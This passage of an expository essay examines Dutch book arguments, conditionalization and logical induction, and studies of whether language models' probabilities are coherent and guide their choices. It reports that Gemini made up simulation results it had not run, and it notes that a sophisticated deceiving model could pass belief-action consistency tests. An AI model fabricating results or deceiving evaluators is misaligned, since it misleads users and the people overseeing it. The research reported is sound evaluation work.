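On the other view, beliefs belong only to individual conversations, because only within a conversation do answers depend on one another and on the same evidence. A conversation has no access to the others, so faulting it for not fitting with them is like faulting Christensen for disagreeing with his wife. On this view, a Dutch book across conversations shows only that they disagree.

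Easwaran and Stern's two conditions help show what is right in each view. Separate contexts cannot share information while answering, which counts against expecting them to agree. But one company trained the model behind them all, and it could have done more to make their answers consistent, for instance by training against conflicts between formats, as Dragonevskiy did. Easwaran and Stern discuss a similar case, in which someone drinks too much and forgets what they learned the night before. The person is not at fault for failing to fit their beliefs to the forgotten ones if we consider only what they could do the next morning, but they may be if we consider both days, because they could have stayed sober. Likewise, a single context may have done everything it could with a question even though the whole system could have done more.

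The other condition, a shared goal, depends on how people use the answers. Someone who asks about a project's cost in one conversation and its completion date in another needs the answers to fit together if both go into one plan. If two strangers with unrelated plans get conflicting answers, the conflict does no direct harm. The company may still want to remove it if it cares about the total accuracy of what it tells people. If one stranger gets 0.25 for rain and the other 0.5, giving both 0.375 would lower their summed squared error by about 0.03 whether or not it rains. But whichever stranger had the better forecast would then get a worse one.

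So it is reasonable to demand that a product give the same price in every conversation, provided that the contexts contain the same relevant information. A model that doesn't do this is a less reliable source of forecasts. But its differing prices don't show that anything has incoherent *beliefs* unless we also have reason to think that a single believer is behind all the conversations. Christensen's example is enough to show that the prices alone don't justify that conclusion, and so far the evidence that contexts resemble one another doesn't justify it either.

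Conflicting answers within one conversation better support a charge of incoherent belief than conflicts across conversations, because we need no theory about how the conversations are related. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) test for both. They take forecasting questions, such as whether a film will score at least 95 percent on a review site, and ask about related events both in separate conversations and together in one. They describe coherence within one conversation as the weaker hypothesis. A model that fails even this test gives conflicting answers although it has its earlier ones in view. But passing proves little, because the model may just have made its later numbers match the earlier ones.

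Smolin and Wilder's method suggests a test that avoids both difficulties. A researcher could have a model reason about a subject without stating any probabilities, then ask each related question in a separate copy of that conversation. The copies would share the same evidence and reasoning, so conflicting answers would be harder to dismiss as a disagreement between unrelated reasoners. No copy would contain the others' answers, so the model could not calculate a probability to fit them.

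## Must credences also fit together as evidence arrives?

Everything so far has concerned credences held at one time. A forecaster also has to revise its credences as news comes in, and most Bayesians accept *conditionalization* as the rule for doing so. Under this rule, someone who learns a proposition *E*, and nothing else, gives every proposition the credence they previously gave it conditional on *E*. If a forecaster's credence in a delay given a storm is 0.5, and it learns only that there is a storm, its credence in a delay should then be 0.5.

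The probability axioms don't require credences to fit together as evidence arrives, so a forecaster could have one coherent set on Monday and a completely different coherent set on Tuesday. The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book argument that credences should also fit together over time. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, reports that Paul Teller published the argument in 1973 and credited Lewis, whose own version did not appear until 1999.

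### A sure loss from three bets

William Talbott gives a numerical example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which we can apply to a storm and a delayed train. An agent has a credence of 0.2 in a storm, 0.2 in a delay and 0.1 in both, so its credence in a delay given a storm is 0.5. These credences are coherent. The agent will soon learn whether there is a storm, and nothing else, but it plans to move to 0.6 for a delay if there is one. A bettor who knows this makes two bets with the agent at once, and a third only if the storm comes:

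1. The bettor sells the agent, for 0.02, a bet that pays 0.10 if there is a storm.
2. The bettor buys from the agent, for 0.50, a bet that pays 1 if there is a delay, with a full refund if there is no storm.
3. If there is a storm, the bettor sells the agent, for 0.60, a bet that pays 1 if there is a delay.

Each bet is fair by the agent's credences at the time, but together they lose money in every case:

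| Agent's result | No storm | Storm and delay | Storm, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on a storm | −0.02 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Refundable bet on a delay | 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Later bet on a delay | not offered | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Total | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

If there is a storm, the agent sells a bet on a delay for 0.50 and buys it back for 0.60, losing 0.10. With the small bet on the storm added, the agent instead loses 0.10 times its credence in a storm, whatever happens. If the agent planned to move to 0.4 instead, the bettor would reverse the two bets on a delay and keep the bet on the storm the same. Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, that nobody can make such a book against a coherent agent who conditionalizes on whichever of the possible pieces of evidence turns up.

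The plan also does badly by the accuracy standard. The agent's present credence in a delay, given a storm, is 0.5, so in that case it expects a squared error of 0.25 from a credence of 0.5 and 0.26 from a credence of 0.6.

### Plans and changes of mind

The bettor has to know in advance whether the agent will end up above or below 0.5. If the agent has no settled way of responding to a storm, it might still arrive at 0.6, but nobody could have arranged the right bets beforehand. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) therefore states Lewis's conclusion as a rule that an agent ought to *plan* to update by conditioning on new evidence.

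This matters because changing one's mind is not the same as contradicting oneself. Someone who sells a bet for 0.50 today and buys it back for 0.60 tomorrow may have reconsidered in between, whereas Armendt's divided-mind inconsistency requires holding two values at the same time. Talbott's agent has such a conflict before any evidence arrives, because it values a bet on a delay in a storm at 0.50 while approving a plan to pay 0.60 for that bet when the storm comes. An agent that planned to move to 0.5 but moved to 0.6 after noticing a mistake in its earlier reasoning has no such conflict, and Lewis's argument gives no reason to criticise it.

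A language model may have no plan in this sense, but a bettor can still discover its rule for updating by copying a conversation, adding a different piece of possible evidence to each copy, and seeing what probability the model gives. The bettor then knows which way to bet in the original conversation, at least if the model's answers don't vary much. This doesn't show whether the model endorses those responses in advance.

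The argument also requires a fixed list of possible evidence, exactly one item of which will turn out to be true. Without such a list, conditionalizing can lead to a sure loss, as the Monty Hall puzzle shows. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. You choose door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the others to show that it is not there. If he opens door 3 and you conditionalize only on "the car is not behind door 3", your credence in door 1 rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The same happens if he opens door 2. A bettor can therefore buy a bet on door 1 from you for 1/3, sell it back for 1/2, and gain 1/6 for certain. The two pieces of evidence overlap, since both are true if the car is behind door 1. Conditionalizing on which door the host opened avoids the sure loss, and your credence in door 1 stays at 1/3 if the host chooses at random when the car is behind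 door 1.

Gallow argues that the sure-loss theorems depend on such assumptions about what an agent might learn, and concludes that the arguments for conditionalization are invalid. A defender can reply that agents should always describe their evidence fully enough to avoid overlaps, but the Dutch book does not justify this extra requirement.

Lewis also assumed that the agent and the bettor learn the truth. Suppose instead that there is a storm, but both become certain that there isn't. The bettor then never offers the last bet, and the agent gains 0.58 if there is no delay. Rescorla repairs the argument by having the bettor offer the last bet whatever they come to believe, again with a refund if there is no storm. An agent who is sure there is no storm expects a refund and has no reason to refuse, so it loses 0.02 however things turn out.

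### Trusting one's future credences

In 1984, Bas van Fraassen used a similar book to defend a much stronger principle, *Reflection*. It requires that your current credence in a proposition, supposing that your future credence in it will be *r*, also be *r*. Most philosophers reject it because people can expect their future credences to be bad. Suppose you know that a drug will make you 90 percent confident tomorrow that you can fly, and today your credence is 0.01. A bettor can buy a bet on your flying from you for 0.01 today, sell it back to you for 0.90 tomorrow, and keep 0.89. You could avoid the loss by becoming 90 percent confident today, but that would be absurd.

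Forgetting has the same effect. Someone who knows which bay they parked in today, but expects to have a credence of only 0.05 next year that they parked there, can buy a bet on that bay for nearly 1 now and sell it back for 0.05 then. Christensen used his example of the couple who disagree about rain against this kind of argument.

It is hard to reject the argument for Reflection without also rejecting Lewis's. Rachael Briggs proposed in 2009 that people should obey Reflection only when they are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence, a condition that rules out cases involving drugs or forgetting. Mahtani's test requires that a set of bets produce a loss under every interpretation of the claims involved. Van Fraassen's Dutch book fails this test, but Mahtani leaves open whether Lewis's passes. Rescorla objects that people bet on propositions, not on uninterpreted sentences,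 so what a sentence might have meant is irrelevant to whether they are sure to lose.

Rescorla answers that van Fraassen's book works only if the bettor never mistakes the agent's later credence. If the bettor might be wrong, the agent comes out ahead in some possible outcomes. The repaired version of Lewis's book needs no such assumption, and a coherent agent who conditionalizes is safe even if it violates Reflection. So in the drug example we can attribute the loss to the drugged reaction, which is not a response to evidence, and keep today's credence of 0.01.

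This distinction is useful for language models, whose probabilities can move for irrelevant reasons. If a remark about coffee reliably raised a model's probability of rain, a user could buy a bet on rain before making the remark and sell it afterwards for a certain profit. The fault would lie in the model's response to the remark, and its first answer might be good.

### The martingale property

Researchers who test how models update often rely on the *martingale property*, a consequence of conditionalization. Under this property, an agent's expected future credence, averaged over the possible evidence, should equal its present credence. Talbott's agent has a credence of 0.125 in a delay given no storm. If it conditionalizes, its expected future credence in a delay is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.2, the same as its present credence. If it instead moves to 0.6 after a storm, as it plans to,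 its expected future credence is 0.22.

A bettor can turn the difference of 0.02 into a sure profit by buying a bet on a delay from the agent for 0.20 and selling the agent 0.475 of a bet on a storm. After the news, the bettor sells the delay bet back for 0.60 if there was a storm or 0.125 if there wasn't. The storm bet makes the profit 0.02 either way. But an agent's expected future credence can match its current credence even when its updates are wrong. Lewis's three bets would still guarantee the agent a loss if it planned to move to 0.6 after a storm and 0.1 after none, although its expected future credence would then be exactly 0.2.

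*Martingale Score* (2025) tests for the property by checking whether a model's prior probabilities predict the direction in which it will change them. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the test to agents that run experiments. It fits a line relating each change in probability to the probability before it. A positive slope indicates entrenchment, in which high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones to fall, and a negative slope indicates over-reaction. Random variation in the answers can also produce a negative slope, since an answer that is too high by chance will probably be followed by a lower one. The study corrects for this by using the model's previous answer to separate real differences in belief from noise.

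Even with that correction, a nonzero slope doesn't necessarily mean that anyone could make a Dutch book against the agent. The martingale property concerns averages weighted by the agent's own probabilities, while researchers average over what actually happens. Consider an overconfident forecaster who gives 0.9 to claims that are true 60 percent of the time and 0.1 to claims that are true 40 percent of the time. When it learns the truth and conditionalizes, its high credences fall by 0.3 on average and its low ones rise by 0.3. The slope is strongly negative, yet every update was correct. A bettor who knew the forecaster's record would make money on average but could lose any particular bet, so the forecaster is badly calibrated but not exploitable.

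### Drift without new evidence

Kim and colleagues, who reduced the drift in models' repeated answers to multiple-choice questions, designed their experiment to test the martingale property. At each step, they give the model all its previous answers and compute its exact probability for each option. Averaged over many runs, these probabilities should stay level, because the model's previous answers add no information about the question. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the averages shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A level average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

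This drift is a fault only if each probability is the model's credence that option C is *correct*. In that case, the model's own answers act as evidence, and since Kim and colleagues average over them using the model's own probabilities, a bettor could guarantee a profit equal to the drift. If the probabilities are instead predictions of the model's own answers, they cannot conflict, because a language model assigns a single joint distribution to sequences of text. That distribution already includes any tendency for C to become more common later in the sequence.

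Starting the sequence with answers the model had given independently made the probabilities steadier. It also raised accuracy on a set of common-sense questions from 50 to 78 percent, although asking the question once did just as well. Steadier probabilities were not always better calibrated. In the fine-tuned model, using five such answers instead of one cut the calibration error on science questions from 0.19 to 0.08 but raised it from 0.12 to 0.16 on a general knowledge test.

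### Updating on evidence in the prompt

Filbry and colleagues test coherence and updating separately, and their Dutch books involve no new evidence. They use thirty sets of forecasting questions, ten each for the rewording rule, the negation rule and the rule that a harder threshold must not be more probable than an easier one. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B broke the rules in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini, for example, gave an 80 percent probability that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 during 2026 and a 90 percent probability that it would close below $140. When they asked the questions within one conversation, Gemini's failure rate fell to 10 percent and Gemma failed on only one of the thirty sets.

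These rates count every conflict, however small, and some of the questions treated as equivalent are not quite the same. Qwen put the probability that federal courts would block a restriction on postal ballots at 70 percent, and the probability that they would strike it down at 60 percent. Filbry and colleagues treat this as a Dutch book, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so a coherent forecaster could give both answers.

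They tested updating with two games. In one, the model identifies an animal by asking up to twenty yes-or-no questions. They compared its probabilities with those that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own estimates of how well each animal fits each answer. In the other, *ProteinWorld*, the prompt describes eight invented kinds of protein, with all the relevant probabilities, and the model has to work out which kind produced a series of measurements. Without reasoning, every model they tested diverged substantially from Bayes' rule in both games. By the end, the models' probability for the right answer was more than 30 percentage points below that of a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments.

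Reasoning helped a great deal. In one small example, the correct probabilities for the two remaining proteins were 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma gave 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning, and the exact probabilities with it. In the animal game, its updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

A harder version of ProteinWorld had no exact formula. Without a programming tool, Gemini correctly chose to simulate but made up the results, assigning a probability of 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was about 0.26. When told not to simulate, it assigned zero probability to two proteins that were still quite possible. With a programming tool, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct answer.

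The failures in the animal game are closer to the kind Lewis's bettor could exploit, because the model's later probabilities conflict with its own earlier estimates. But the researchers fixed equal starting probabilities and added new animals as the game went on, which strict conditionalization does not allow. To make an actual Dutch book, a bettor would need prices the model had given for the possible answers and animals before each question. In ProteinWorld, the wrong answers conflict with probabilities in the prompt, so they are exploitable only if the model would also trade at those probabilities. Otherwise, someone betting against Gemma's 0.643 would expect to gain about 0.32 but could still lose. An agent that gives zero probability to a live possibility and then conditionalizes can never recover from the mistake, yet it may never face a sure loss.

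### Learning from a Bayesian's guesses

Someone can even conditionalize perfectly and learn nothing from the past about the future. If they are certain that a coin is fair and that its tosses are independent, their credence in heads on the next toss will still be 0.5 after a hundred heads in a row. No bettor can guarantee a profit from them, because their credence in heads conditional on that run was already 0.5 before the first toss.

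Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found models that seemed to learn almost as little. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user, who then revealed the right choice. The model had to infer the user's fixed preferences about price, duration and other features. Gemma 2 9B was right 37 percent of the time after both the first round and the fifth, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The accuracy of a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly rose from 58 to 81 percent.

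Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma on examples of the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its many wrong guesses in early rounds. Gemma's final accuracy rose to 76 percent, compared with 61 percent when it was trained on the users' actual choices. After training on the program's recommendations, Gemma and two other small models agreed with the program about 80 percent of the time. The training also improved Gemma's accuracy on tasks it didn't cover, from 37 to 66 percent on hotel recommendations and from 54 to 73 percent on shopping for real products.

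This is strong evidence that the models learned better, but not that they avoid sure loss, because they recommended flights and did not state prices for bets. To look for a Dutch book over time, a researcher would have to ask a model how likely each choice was, how it would revise its other probabilities after learning of each one, and what those probabilities were once it learned the actual choice.

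The results with human users show how far apart the two standards can be. These users did not always choose according to their stated preferences, and the fine-tuned models predicted their choices better than the Bayesian program did. The program applied Bayes' rule exactly, but to a model of the users that did not allow for inconsistent choices.

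## What can be asked of a system that cannot work out every logical consequence?

Conditionalization covers changes of mind that come from new evidence, but people also change their minds by thinking. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer whose program we know but whose output we haven't seen. We may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss we missed. Or we may know the input but not have worked out what the program does with it, in which case we could find the output by calculation alone.

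The probability axioms do not allow uncertainty that calculation could remove. If one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then every claim implies that it is, including "1 + 1 = 2", so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly coherent reasoner must therefore be certain of every logical and mathematical truth, including theorems that nobody has proved yet. Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

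### A distant digit

No computer is likely ever to compute the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. A sensible person would give each of the ten possible digits a credence of 0.1, and these credences are coherent if all ten digits count as possible outcomes, but only one digit is mathematically possible. If the digit is 4, a bettor who knew this could buy a bet on 4 for 0.10 and be certain of collecting 1, so the sensible person's exploitability is 0.90. Someone who was certain for no reason that the digit was 9 would have an exploitability of 1 if wrong and 0 if right. The strict standard would therefore count this person's credences as coherent after a lucky guess, but never the sensible person's.

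A Dutch book looked like evidence of a fault because the agent could in principle discover the loss by reasoning alone, but here that reasoning would take more computing power than anyone will ever have.

The standard is also out of reach when the propositions involve no mathematics. Dragonevskiy cites a 1988 result that deciding whether a set of probabilities is coherent is *NP-complete*. A proposed solution to such a problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster gives probability 1 to each of several hundred statements such as "Ann or Bob will come, or Carol won't". These probabilities are coherent only if some guest list makes all the statements true, and finding such a list is a classic hard search problem. Andrews notes that the linear program for exploitability can be solved in polynomial time, but that is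 relative to the number of events and possible outcomes, and the number of outcomes can double with each new question.

If no feasible reasoner can meet a standard, failing to meet it doesn't necessarily show irrationality. But this doesn't excuse every failure. Andrews and Sarkar's fourteen questions about a share's return involve only four possible outcomes, and GPT-OSS-120B gave almost perfectly coherent answers when given them all at once. The difficulty of logic therefore doesn't explain why its answers conflicted when the questions were asked separately.

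One relaxed standard requires probabilities to respect an implication only once the reasoner has proved it. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what the probabilities should be before then. A reasoner could keep assigning probability 0.9 to the distant digit being a 9 until it proved what the digit was.

### Limiting the bettor

Garrabrant and colleagues still forbid exploitation, but only by traders whose computing time is limited. They imagine a reasoner who posts a price every day for each sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true. A *deductive process*, such as a program that searches for proofs, publishes more theorems each day. Traders see the prices and decide what to buy and sell. The time a trader takes to work out its strategy for day *n* may grow no faster than some polynomial in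 *n*, such as *n*².

We value a trader's holdings on a given day under every assignment of true and false that the theorems published so far have not ruled out. A trader *exploits* the market if, across all days and all these assignments, the value of its holdings never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

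Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most 5 by then, and it gains 0.50 every day afterward. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose a proof will show that at least one of two sentences is true, although neither can be proved individually. A trader that buys ten shares of one at 0.20 and ten of the other at 0.30 spends 5, and its shares will be worth at least 10 once that proof appears.

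The traders must also adjust their orders continuously as prices change. Otherwise, the sentence "my price today is below 0.50" would have no stable price. Traders would rush to buy it at any price below 0.50, because it would be true, and to sell it at 0.50 or above, because it would be false. If their orders change gradually, there is a price at which they do neither. Garrabrant and colleagues use this fact to construct a logical inductor. Each day their algorithm combines a growing collection of traders into one and finds prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

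### Good behaviour in the long run

The prices of a logical inductor converge over time to coherent values. They reflect many relationships between sentences long before anyone can prove the individual sentences. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. If the prices of the three possible outputs repeatedly added up to more than 1.05, a trader could profit without limit by repeatedly selling one share of each and waiting for the program to finish. So on day *n*, the three prices for the program's *n*th input must add up to nearly 1 once *n* is large enough, even if the program won't finish for centuries.

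A logical inductor also learns to give a probability of about 10 percent to a distant digit of π being a 7, if no efficient method predicts such digits. Coherence alone doesn't require this, because someone who is always certain of a 9 is coherent at every moment if all ten digits count as possible. But a trader who sells this person a bet on 9 for each new digit will profit without limit, since the digit is usually something else.

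The logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee anything about a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still one if we set all its prices to zero on the 23rd day. The same is true of any finite number of days, because nobody can make an unlimited profit in that time. Limiting traders' computing time doesn't prevent them from profiting on a single question. Some very fast trader has the right answer for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit written into its program and can make a profit of 0.90 on it. The criterion allows this because the profit is finite.

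It is also impossible to calculate in general how long a logical inductor will take to behave well. Suppose a program could compute a deadline by which the price of any provable sentence must rise above 0.99, another for 0.999, and so on. We could then find out whether any sentence was provable by searching for a proof while watching for a missed deadline, since the price of an unprovable sentence always ends up below 1. But no program can decide provability in arithmetic, so no program can compute these deadlines. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for particular tasks. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use.

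Even the choice of polynomial time is somewhat arbitrary. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that if we look only at certain increasingly distant days, the same prices also withstand traders who may take exponential time. The choice of traders therefore matters less in the long run than one might expect, though it matters a great deal for a system that has to answer today.

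### From prices to decisions

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) apply a similar idea to choices. They imagine an agent choosing between 0.6 for certain and the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Standard decision theory can only recommend working out the digit. If the agent can't do that, and the digit is as unpredictable as a coin toss, it should surely take the 0.6. But Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could tell us in practice what odds to accept on a single open question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. They therefore judge an agent by how it learns over an endless series of decisions.

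Each time it faces a decision, the agent picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. The agent also considers a set of *hypotheses*, which are rules that recommend an option and promise a certain reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of the promises.

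Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a known sum and a new, more distant binary digit. The rule "take the sum, and expect exactly that much" always yields the reward it predicts, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least as high as the sum. The rule "take the digit, and expect slightly less than 0.5" yields at least the reward it predicts on average, so the estimates must approach or exceed the larger of the sum and 0.5. Since the estimates can't exceed the actual rewards, the agent has to learn to take the sum when it is above 0.5 and the digit when it is below.

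It follows that if the agent can easily identify an option that always guarantees at least a certain amount, it will earn at least that much on average in the long run. An agent that can refuse to bet will therefore not keep losing money to Dutch books. But this result is about choices, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether they could strengthen their requirement so that it also implies the kind of coherence that logical inductors achieve. De Finetti proved that coherence is equivalent to safety from sure loss, but nobody has shown that this holds for agents like these.

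The agent also needs more computing power than the hypotheses it considers. Except in trivial cases, an agent that meets the requirement for every hypothesis computable within a given time limit can't itself run within that limit.

### A finite ladder of tests

For existing models, we need limits that apply to a finite set of answers, such as Dragonevskiy's limit of *k* propositions per book. Checking a negation takes two propositions, checking a transitive relation such as "older than" takes three, and checking longer chains takes more. Suppose a model is certain that Ann is older than Bob, Bob is older than Carol, and Carol is older than Dan, but gives zero probability to Ann being older than Dan. Any three of these answers are consistent, so exploitability is zero up to *k* = 3, but a bettor who can combine all four can guarantee a profit of 0.25 per unit staked.

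For any fixed *k*, the cost of checking grows only polynomially with the number of propositions, but it rises quickly with *k*. These are the numbers of sets to check if a model has answered thirty questions and we don't know in advance which are related:

| Propositions per book | Sets to check | Most outcomes in each set |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 435 | 4 |
| 3 | 4,060 | 8 |
| 4 | 27,405 | 16 |
| 5 | 142,506 | 32 |
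| 30 | 1 | about 1.07 billion |

Limiting the number of propositions does not solve the problem of π, because a bet on its 10¹⁰⁰th digit involves only one proposition. Dragonevskiy deals with this by choosing an *inference system*, the set of logical rules that determines which outcomes count as possible. If the rules imply that a digit has exactly one value but don't include the arithmetic needed to calculate π, all ten values remain possible and a credence of 0.1 in each is safe.

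Dragonevskiy predicted that training a model against bettors at one level would make it more coherent on new examples at that level, but not at the next. The results were mixed. Training against two-proposition bettors left conflicts over "*P* and *Q*" about as large as in the untrained model but reduced conflicts over transitive relations, although both involve three propositions. He suggests that the improvement depends more on the words used in training than on the logical pattern. We therefore can't infer how a model will do at one level from its results at the level below.

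### Is it worth getting closer?

Staffel (2018), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, argues that less irrational degrees of belief are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. In a review of the book, Field (2021) raises a doubt that Staffel has to answer: if ideal rationality requires certainty in every logical truth, we may wonder whether it is worth bothering with. According to *Settling the Unsettled*, Staffel replies that reducing incoherence reduces the losses that Dutch books can cause, and that some ways of doing so also guarantee greater accuracy. It matters how incoherence is reduced, because Konek's example of Joshua and the coin showed that a less exploitable person can still make worse choices.

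Dragonevskiy proves that the accuracy guarantee holds at every level of the ladder. If a model's answers fail the tests at some level, moving them to the nearest set that passes lowers the total squared error whatever happens, even if deeper conflicts remain. For example, someone who gives 0.12 to each of the ten possible values of the distant digit has credences that add up to 1.20. Reducing each to 0.10 lowers the summed squared error from 0.904 to 0.900 whichever digit is correct. This correction requires no knowledge of π.

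Full coherence would require certainty about the right digit. Moving towards that digit would improve accuracy, but this guarantee is of no use to a reasoner that doesn't know which digit is right. Choosing one at random and becoming certain of it gives an error of 0 if the choice is right and 2 if it is wrong, for an average of 1.8. Staffel's argument therefore gives a reasoner good reason to remove the conflicts it can find, but not to imitate an omniscient reasoner by becoming certain.

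Approximate coherence also limits how quickly errors build up in a chain of reasoning. Define a model's *doubt* about a claim as 1 minus its credence in that claim. Suppose that at each step, the model's doubt about the conclusion exceeds its total doubt about the premises by at most 0.01. If it starts from a claim with a credence of 0.95 and takes five steps, each using one further premise with a credence of at least 0.99, its final doubt is at most 0.05 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.15, so its credence in the final conclusion is at least 0.85.

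### A standard for a deployed model

We can reasonably ask that no bettor with specified abilities be able to guarantee more than a small, specified profit against the system. Whoever sets the standard has to say which logical relations the bettor may use, how many propositions it may combine, and how much profit is tolerable. The relations should be ones that the model can recognise when asked. If a model recognises that two questions are equivalent but gives them different probabilities, the difficulty of logic doesn't excuse the inconsistency. When a set of questions has only a few possible outcomes, as with share returns, we don't need to limit the number of propositions and can ask for full coherence up to rounding.

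Dragonevskiy proposes applying such a test while a model is in use. A separate program, fixed in advance, would check each answer against the model's answers to closely related questions, and the system would decline to answer if the program found a Dutch book. This is computationally feasible because the program checks only the claims around one answer, but it can't detect conflicts with less closely related claims.

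A model that was confident for no reason about distant digits of π would still pass a test of this kind. To catch that fault, we could use repeated bets, as logical induction does, but for a limited time. Suppose a researcher asks about a thousand digits that are known but that the model can't work out, and the model gives a probability of 0.9 that each one is a 9. A trader who sells the model a bet on each digit for 0.9, paying 1 if the digit is a 9, takes in 900 and pays out roughly 100. This isn't a Dutch book, since the trader would have lost 100 if every digit had been a 9, and the researcher needs to know the answers to settle the bets.

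## Do a model's stated probabilities guide its choices?

A Dutch book against a model's stated probabilities is evidence about its beliefs only if those probabilities help explain what it does. A model that states a probability of 0.9 that a distant digit of π is 9 might still turn down a real bet at those odds. Similarly, if a medical assistant says a patient has a 70 percent chance of heart disease but bases its recommendations on something else, inconsistent percentages would be a fault in its reports and might not be evidence about the views it acts on.

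Hedden argued that even an agent that reasons by expected value need not bet at odds that match its credences, so offering a model bets would not settle whether its stated probabilities guide its choices. We also rarely know what a model values. A model that recommends a test for a patient with a 10 percent risk of disease may be overestimating the risk, or it may treat a missed disease as much worse than an unnecessary test.

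### Two tests of a stated probability

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two tests that don't require knowing what the model values. The researchers ask the model for a probability in one context and a decision about the same case in another.

The first test is whether the stated probability contains all the information about the outcome that the model uses in its choice. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 percent chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 patients, and 20 of those patients have it, compared with 10 of the other 60. The diagnosed patients are more likely to have the disease even though the model stated the same probability for everyone, so it must have used information that its stated probabilities don't include.

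A model that stated random numbers and made random choices would pass the first test, so the second test checks whether the model's choices change with its stated probabilities. As the stated probability of disease rises, the model should more often choose actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. It doesn't have to switch at a sharp cut-off, because the test measures only how often it chooses each action.

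Both conditions hold for a wide class of agents, including those that choose partly at random or tend to stick to a default. But the value of an action must depend only on whether the patient is ill, not on anything else in the record. Without this assumption, we could explain any choice by saying that the model valued that action more for that patient. The assumption can also make a sincere model fail. If a model diagnoses older patients more readily because it treats a missed disease as more harmful to them, and older patients are also more often ill, its choices will carry extra information about who is ill. Yamin and colleagues count this as part of the model's belief, because an observer who sees only the choices could not tell whether the information came from the model's beliefs or its values.

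They also prove that nothing more can be tested in this way. If a model meets both conditions, some nearly rational agent that really held the stated probabilities would behave just as the model does. Meeting them does not show that the model holds those probabilities, and a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass too.

### Medical diagnoses

The researchers used four diagnostic tasks, each with 200 patients and five repetitions per patient. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. To measure failures of the first test, they trained a program to predict each patient's true condition from the model's stated probability, and checked how much its squared error fell when they added the model's choice as an input. If the stated probability captured all the model's information about the condition, adding the choice would not reduce the error.

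| Model | Heart disease | Infant colic | Childhood fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22% | −3% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 11% | 5% | 30% |

A separate statistical test found some extra information in the choices for all sixteen combinations of model and task. The average improvement was about 15 percent for Llama and 5 or 6 percent for the others. The stronger models' failures are therefore small on average, but not on the heart disease task.

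Random variation may explain part of this. When the researchers repeated a question, the stated probabilities typically varied by about 10 percentage points. If each answer is a noisy reading of a steadier belief, the model's choice is a second reading of that belief, and the two together predict the patient's condition better than either does alone.

The models did better on the second test. Choices clearly tracked the stated probabilities in nine of the sixteen combinations, and the results were compatible with this but less clear in six more. The only clear failure was Llama on fever. Llama's stated probabilities were also the least stable. They changed by about 22 percentage points when Llama was told that its answers would be scored by squared error, while the other models' answers changed no more than they did when the same question was repeated.

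### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

If any single answer is noisy, it makes sense to combine many. Smolin and Wilder collected sixteen kinds of output for each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying werewolves in the party game, and predicting results of social science experiments. Three outputs were reports of likelihood: a number, a choice among five ranges, and a verbal rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient.

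They assume that each case has one hidden number between 0 and 1, and that each output depends on this number plus random noise. A higher number must always make a "yes" more likely. They estimate these relationships from some of the cases. Then, for each new case, they infer the hidden number from the three reports and use it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also do the reverse, inferring the number from the decisions and using it to predict the reports.

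The measure of success is *concordance*, the proportion of pairs of cases with different outputs that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. Predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and those for weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not improve the predictions, so one seems to be enough.

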